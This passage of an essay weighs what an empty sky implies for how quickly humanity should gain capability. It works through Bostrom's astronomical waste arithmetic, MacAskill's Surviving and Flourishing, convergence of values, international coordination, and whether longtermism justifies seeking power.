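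The formula also assumes that civilisations behave independently. If there were a 20 per cent chance that some law of nature made travel between stars impossible, the chance of an empty sky would be at least 20 per cent, however many civilisations there were and however much they wanted to expand.

p could be low even if civilisations keep wanting power. To expand visibly, a civilisation has to survive, become able to expand, want to expand, and do so in a way we can detect. Suppose the chances of meeting these four conditions, each given the ones before, are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. Multiplying them gives a p of 0.001. With 1,000 civilisations, there would then be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none, even though half of those able to expand would want to.

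A civilisation might want power and still avoid being seen. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that intelligent species may keep quiet because they fear attracting attention, or that conspicuous ones tend to be wiped out. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread between the stars without using energy on the scale of a galaxy. It recommends looking for faint signs of technology and for alien objects in our Solar System, such as on the Moon.

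A civilisation can also be very powerful without spreading. Ćirković expects compact civilisations, and Smart predicts that civilisations turn inwards. If either kind used its star's whole output, its waste heat would be only about one ten-billionth of its galaxy's light, far too little for G-HAT to detect.

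## What follows for decisions about how fast to gain capability?

Capability here means power to do things, not power over other people. Seeing no signs of other civilisations gives us very little evidence about whether humanity should hurry to gain more of it. The answer depends on what we would lose by waiting and what we would risk by hurrying.

### Present suffering and natural disasters

Gaining capability faster could save people who would otherwise die before help arrived. This argument is stronger for diseases that nobody can cure, such as Alzheimer's, than for most child deaths. Nearly 5 million children die each year before the age of five, but most of them die of causes that medicine can already prevent or treat, so they need money and clinics more than new discoveries.

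More capability could also protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit by about half an hour, which no earlier society could have done. But natural disasters very rarely threaten the whole species. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that one will destroy humanity or its prospects at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the chance that human activity will do so at roughly 1 in 6.

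Ord estimates that ten years of exposure to natural disasters carries a risk of about 1 in 100,000. Humanity would be less safe if hurrying brought complete protection ten years sooner but raised the risk from human technology by more than that. Faster growth in general might not bring this protection either. Assadi notes that protection against such disasters is a global public good, so each country gains only part of the benefit and may leave the expense to others.

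### Keeping options open

People who are unsure what is valuable have a reason to gain abilities that would be useful whatever the answer is. The research organisation Forethought compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but can still get a good education. The online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that wealth, health and knowledge serve almost any values, and that locking in values people would later have changed could be disastrous.

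More options cannot hurt a single agent that never makes mistakes, because it can ignore those it doesn't want. But they can hurt a civilisation, because any of its members might take an option that everyone else would leave alone. The tools that let a laboratory design a vaccine in weeks may let someone else design a virus. In 2019 Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

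Taking some options also closes off others. A civilisation that can launch self-replicating probes can still choose not to, but once it has launched one, it may be unable to recall it. Similarly, a society that used an ability to fix its values permanently could lose all its other options.

Options are worth having only if someone eventually uses them. The essay describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which a simulated assistant tried to maximise how many situations another agent could reach. The assistant opened a door for the other agent without knowing what that agent wanted. But when it planned only a short way ahead, it blocked the entrance to a tunnel that offered few choices but had a large reward at the far end.

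Keeping options open also takes time, during which things can go wrong. Suppose a civilisation has two irreversible plans, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing, and doesn't know which is which. Choosing now has an expected value of 0.5. Studying the question first would raise this to 1, but suppose that the civilisation has a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying itself in the meantime. After t years of study, the expected value is

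0.99ᵗ

This falls below 0.5 after 69 years, so studying for longer would be worse than guessing. With a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent, the civilisation could study for about 6,900 years before reaching that point.

In *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) includes this condition in his idea of "viatopia", a state of society from which people could find their way to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks it would probably combine many open possibilities with a very low risk of permanent catastrophe. Uncertainty about values is therefore a good reason to gain abilities that make mistakes easier to survive or undo, such as disease surveillance and food reserves, but a poor reason to hurry towards technologies with which a single mistake could be final. Bostrom calls choosing the order in which technologies are developed in this way "differential technological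 development".

### Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

If the aim is total welfare, and each further star could support more happy people, every year in which nobody uses the stars is a loss. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated its size for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

- The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars.
- Advanced computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second.
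- Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ minds at any one time. If each lives for a century, a century's delay prevents 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. Bostrom also made a more cautious estimate, which assumes 10 billion biological humans around each star and no simulated minds. Each second of delay then prevents more than 10 trillion lives.

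Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small fraction of what they could support, whereas a permanent failure loses nearly all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of such a failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

His figure follows if the stars would support equally valuable lives for T years. Let s be the chance of success without delay, and p the amount by which a delay of D years raises it. The two policies are equally good when

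(s + p) × (T − D) = s × T

which gives

D = p × T / (s + p)

Since s + p cannot exceed 1, D is at least p × T. With T at a billion years, the longest worthwhile delays are at least these:

| Reduction in the risk of permanent failure | Delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 10 million years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 years |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 years |
| 1 in a billion | 1 year |

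The comparison assumes that future lives are worth living, that a life does not count for less because many others exist, and that value in the distant future counts nearly as much as value now. Bostrom thinks his conclusion still holds with some discounting of future value, but it does not hold with much. If each year counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about one year.

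The case for waiting also assumes that waiting makes success more likely. If war and other present dangers carry a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of permanent catastrophe, a ten-year pause adds about one percentage point of risk, so the pause is worthwhile only if it reduces later risks by more than that. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth might lower the total risk, because richer people spend more on safety and humanity would pass through the dangerous period sooner. Bostrom's comparison therefore supports accepting a long delay to gain safety, but it doesn't show that going slowly is safe.

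### Why people alive now may prefer speed

Bostrom found a stronger case for speed on a person-affecting view that counts mainly the people who exist now. If none of them will live long enough to benefit from space colonisation, they would each lose about 40 years of life on average if humanity went extinct. Preventing extinction would then be very important, but it would not outweigh everything else.

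He thought, however, that technology to halt ageing might arrive in time to benefit some people alive today, and that putting the chance below about 1 per cent would be overconfident. Someone who cares about present people should then want humanity to survive and the technology to arrive before those people die.

A simple calculation shows how much this changes the answer. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Suppose a new technology would let everyone alive when it arrived live for a very long time. A year's delay would deny that benefit to 0.75 per cent of people, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk would deny it to 1 per cent on average. Reducing the risk by one point would therefore justify a delay of up to about 16 months, compared with 10 million years on the total view.

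This example assumes that the technology would work and that people would have access to it. Even so, sixteen months per percentage point allows considerable caution, because few safety measures take that long for each point of risk they remove if the danger is as large as Ord believes.

### Improving what power is used for

A civilisation could survive, become immensely powerful and still use its power badly. MacAskill distinguishes Surviving, the chance that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we do. He measures Flourishing as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future, one in which things go exceptionally well.

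Suppose that Surviving is 80 per cent and Flourishing is 10 per cent, which is close to his own view. Removing all the risk to survival would add

0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

or 2 per cent of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as the best would add

0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10 to just 12.5 per cent would be as good as removing the whole risk to survival.

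These numbers compare solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. A small reduction in the risk of nuclear war may be much easier to achieve than a small, lasting improvement in what people value a million years from now. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of similar priority. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists possible measures, such as better rules for settling space and for collective decisions, but nobody has examined them in depth.

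MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object in *Beyond existential risk* that Bostrom's priority on avoiding existential catastrophe assumes that nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. A defender can reply that Bostrom also counts any permanent and drastic loss of potential as an existential catastrophe, which would include a future stuck at 10 per cent of its potential. This answers only part of the objection, because improving a future from 60 to 70 per cent of its potential would prevent no catastrophe but would still be worth far more than reaching it a century earlier.

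Readers have also objected that the series says little about futures that are worse than nothing. If a powerful civilisation might create suffering on a vast scale, survival is worth less and preventing the worst outcomes may matter most. MacAskill accepts that these risks could be the top priority on some views. He tentatively gives bad things such as suffering 4 to 10 times as much weight as comparable goods, but expects people to create them less often than they miss chances to do good.

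### Would people with abundant resources use them well?

We would have less reason to worry about how power is used if people became more generous as they grew richer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) explains why they might. Most people benefit less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, whereas helping a second stranger does about as much good as helping the first.

Suppose a woman gets a benefit of ln(c) from spending c units on herself, and one-millionth of a unit of benefit from each unit she spends on others. The last unit she spends on herself adds about 1/c, so she spends a million units on herself and gives away the rest. If she has a billion units, she gives away 99.9 per cent, even though she hardly cares about anyone else.

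So far, the very rich have not behaved like this. Forethought estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. That figure could understate their generosity, since some may plan to give more when they die, but it hardly supports the idea that wealth alone makes people give.

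The model also assumes that selfish desires can eventually be satisfied. But someone might value twice as many years of bliss twice as much, or collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. Others might want larger monuments than their rivals, and then no amount of wealth would satisfy everyone.

Even generous people would still have to agree on what is good. People agree about health and wealth today partly because these help with so many goals, and they might disagree far more once they could shape lives exactly as they wished. Forethought compares this to people who start in the same place and walk in slightly different directions, so that they are close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

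More time to think may not lead people whose values have diverged to agree. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, the truth may be so strange that people refuse to act on it. If there are no such facts, people who begin with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Forethought's argument is stronger in the second case, because in the first it partly relies on guessing what the moral truth would be like.

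People who disagree could still trade. One group might want the Milky Way for comfortable human communities, and another might want to fill other galaxies with as much happiness as possible. If each left the other's region alone, both could get nearly everything they wanted. Trade works less well when two groups want to use the same resources in incompatible ways, and threats could ruin it. For example, a group could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals to extort resources from people who care about them.

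MacAskill once put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent, partly because of the possibility of trade. Those figures are personal judgements. The argument about trade works only if many groups still have something to trade with, so gaining capability in a way that leaves one group in control could lose far more value than gaining it slowly.

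### Three ways to relieve the pressure to compete

A society that wants to go slowly may be unable to while its rivals hurry. Of Assadi's three conditions that could relieve this pressure, an agreement is the easiest to reverse if it goes wrong, but it is hard to make sure that everyone keeps it. If inspectors have a 30 per cent chance each year of discovering a secret programme, one that needs ten years to give its owner a decisive lead has about a 3 per cent chance of escaping discovery, while one that needs only two years has a 49 per cent chance. Agreements are therefore better suited to slow, conspicuous projects such as building reactors than to work that a small team can finish quickly.

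Inspections also give away secrets, and so can the bargaining that comes before an agreement. Assadi suggests that cryptography might one day help with the bargaining by letting states reveal only the relevant facts, but he adds that new technology might also make deception more effective. Enforcement is another weakness. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from countries that try to build bombs, but it has no force of its own to stop them.

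A society can adopt better defences without anyone's permission, but defensive equipment can also make it safer to attack others. If only one country could block nuclear missiles, it might use its own to conquer the world, so other countries would have good reason to fear its shield. Shelters, air filters and vaccines are less threatening, especially if a country shares them, though an army immune to a disease could also spread it. Strong defence would also protect cruel governments, and a ruler whom nobody could threaten would have less to fear from mistreating his people.

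A central authority could do the most, because it could forbid an arms race and punish anyone who resumed it, but it could also do the most harm. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter that Assadi quotes, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a global totalitarian state might be far more stable than any tyranny so far. With no outside world, its leaders would have no example of a better way of life, and they could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. It's also easier to stop all change than to pick out the changes that would endanger the regime.

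Some historical evidence supports this argument. Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms of the Soviet Union partly because its economy was falling behind the West's, and a world state would face no such comparison. But contact with a freer society does not always weaken a dictatorship. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in 2009 that East Germans who could watch West German television were more satisfied with life under communism, apparently because they enjoyed the entertainment. Tyrannies also collapse because their leaders quarrel, and the leaders of a world state would quarrel too.

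New technology might let a tyranny last much longer. Longer lives and AI systems with stable goals might help humanity hold to a chosen future, but they would also let a dictator avoid the problem of succession and enforce his orders without relying on soldiers who might refuse. A tyranny with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year lasts a century on average. If technology and the absence of rivals reduced that chance to 0.001 per cent, the average would rise to 100,000 years.

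Assadi suggests that promoting coordination between states may be more promising than promoting a world government. In support of this, when an agreement breaks down, states are usually back where they started and can try again, but people cannot if a world government becomes a permanent tyranny. That favours starting with agreements and shared defences, and creating a central authority only if it has narrow tasks, divided control and powers that expire. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill similarly argued that it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligent AI than for any single actor to do so.

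Even this order could be fatal if a catastrophe is close and states keep failing to agree, because it means waiting for a safer arrangement. The case for central authority is strongest in such an emergency, but a would-be dictator also has a strong reason to claim that one has arrived.

### Does concern for the far future justify seeking power?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority. Critics such as the philosopher Émile Torres argue that it can make extreme actions look reasonable. If 10³⁸ lives a century are at stake, a tiny increase in the chance of securing them seems to outweigh almost any harm to people now. Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, warned in 2021 that this way of thinking could make present problems seem almost insignificant and justify nearly anything that helped humanity spread beyond the Earth.

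Doubts about convergence make the worry more serious. If other people probably won't come to share my values, I may think I can secure a good future only by gaining as much power as I can. Two groups that reasoned this way would each want power to protect the future from the other, and would end up in the same kind of race as two states that fear each other.

Forethought replies with a numerical example. Suppose that people's values never converge, and that someone has a billionth of the world's power. Because of trade, the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth to her if she had all the power. If she spends her life seeking power, she multiplies her share by 100 and the future becomes worth a millionth of that maximum, so she gains about one part in a million.

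Suppose instead that people's values would broadly converge, with Surviving at 80 per cent and Flourishing at 10 per cent. She could do as much good by raising the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000, without seeking power for herself. Forethought thinks a dedicated person can do more than that, and concludes that cooperative work usually has the greater effect.

This may persuade an ordinary citizen, but it is much less reassuring about presidents and the heads of very large companies. At the same exchange rate, someone who gained a thousandth of the world's power would get about 1 per cent of the maximum, 10,000 times as much as the woman in the example. Forethought allows for an exception where people can increase their power enormously, and those are the people critics have most reason to fear.

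A better reply starts from uncertainty about what is good. Anyone who takes control of the future may impose a mistake on it, and a small ruling group is less likely to include the people who would notice. The larger the future, the worse such a mistake would be. So someone who cares about the far future, and admits she might be wrong about what is good, has a strong reason to keep power widely spread. MacAskill also says his case doesn't require maximising good results by any means, which leaves room for limits on what people may do to gain influence.

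The reply shows that longtermism, properly understood, does not justify seizing power. People can still misapply it, though their misuse would not refute it. Lenin also expected the state to wither away once it had served its purpose. A person who says she wants power only for the sake of future generations is more believable if she supports courts, elections and inspections that could stop her too.
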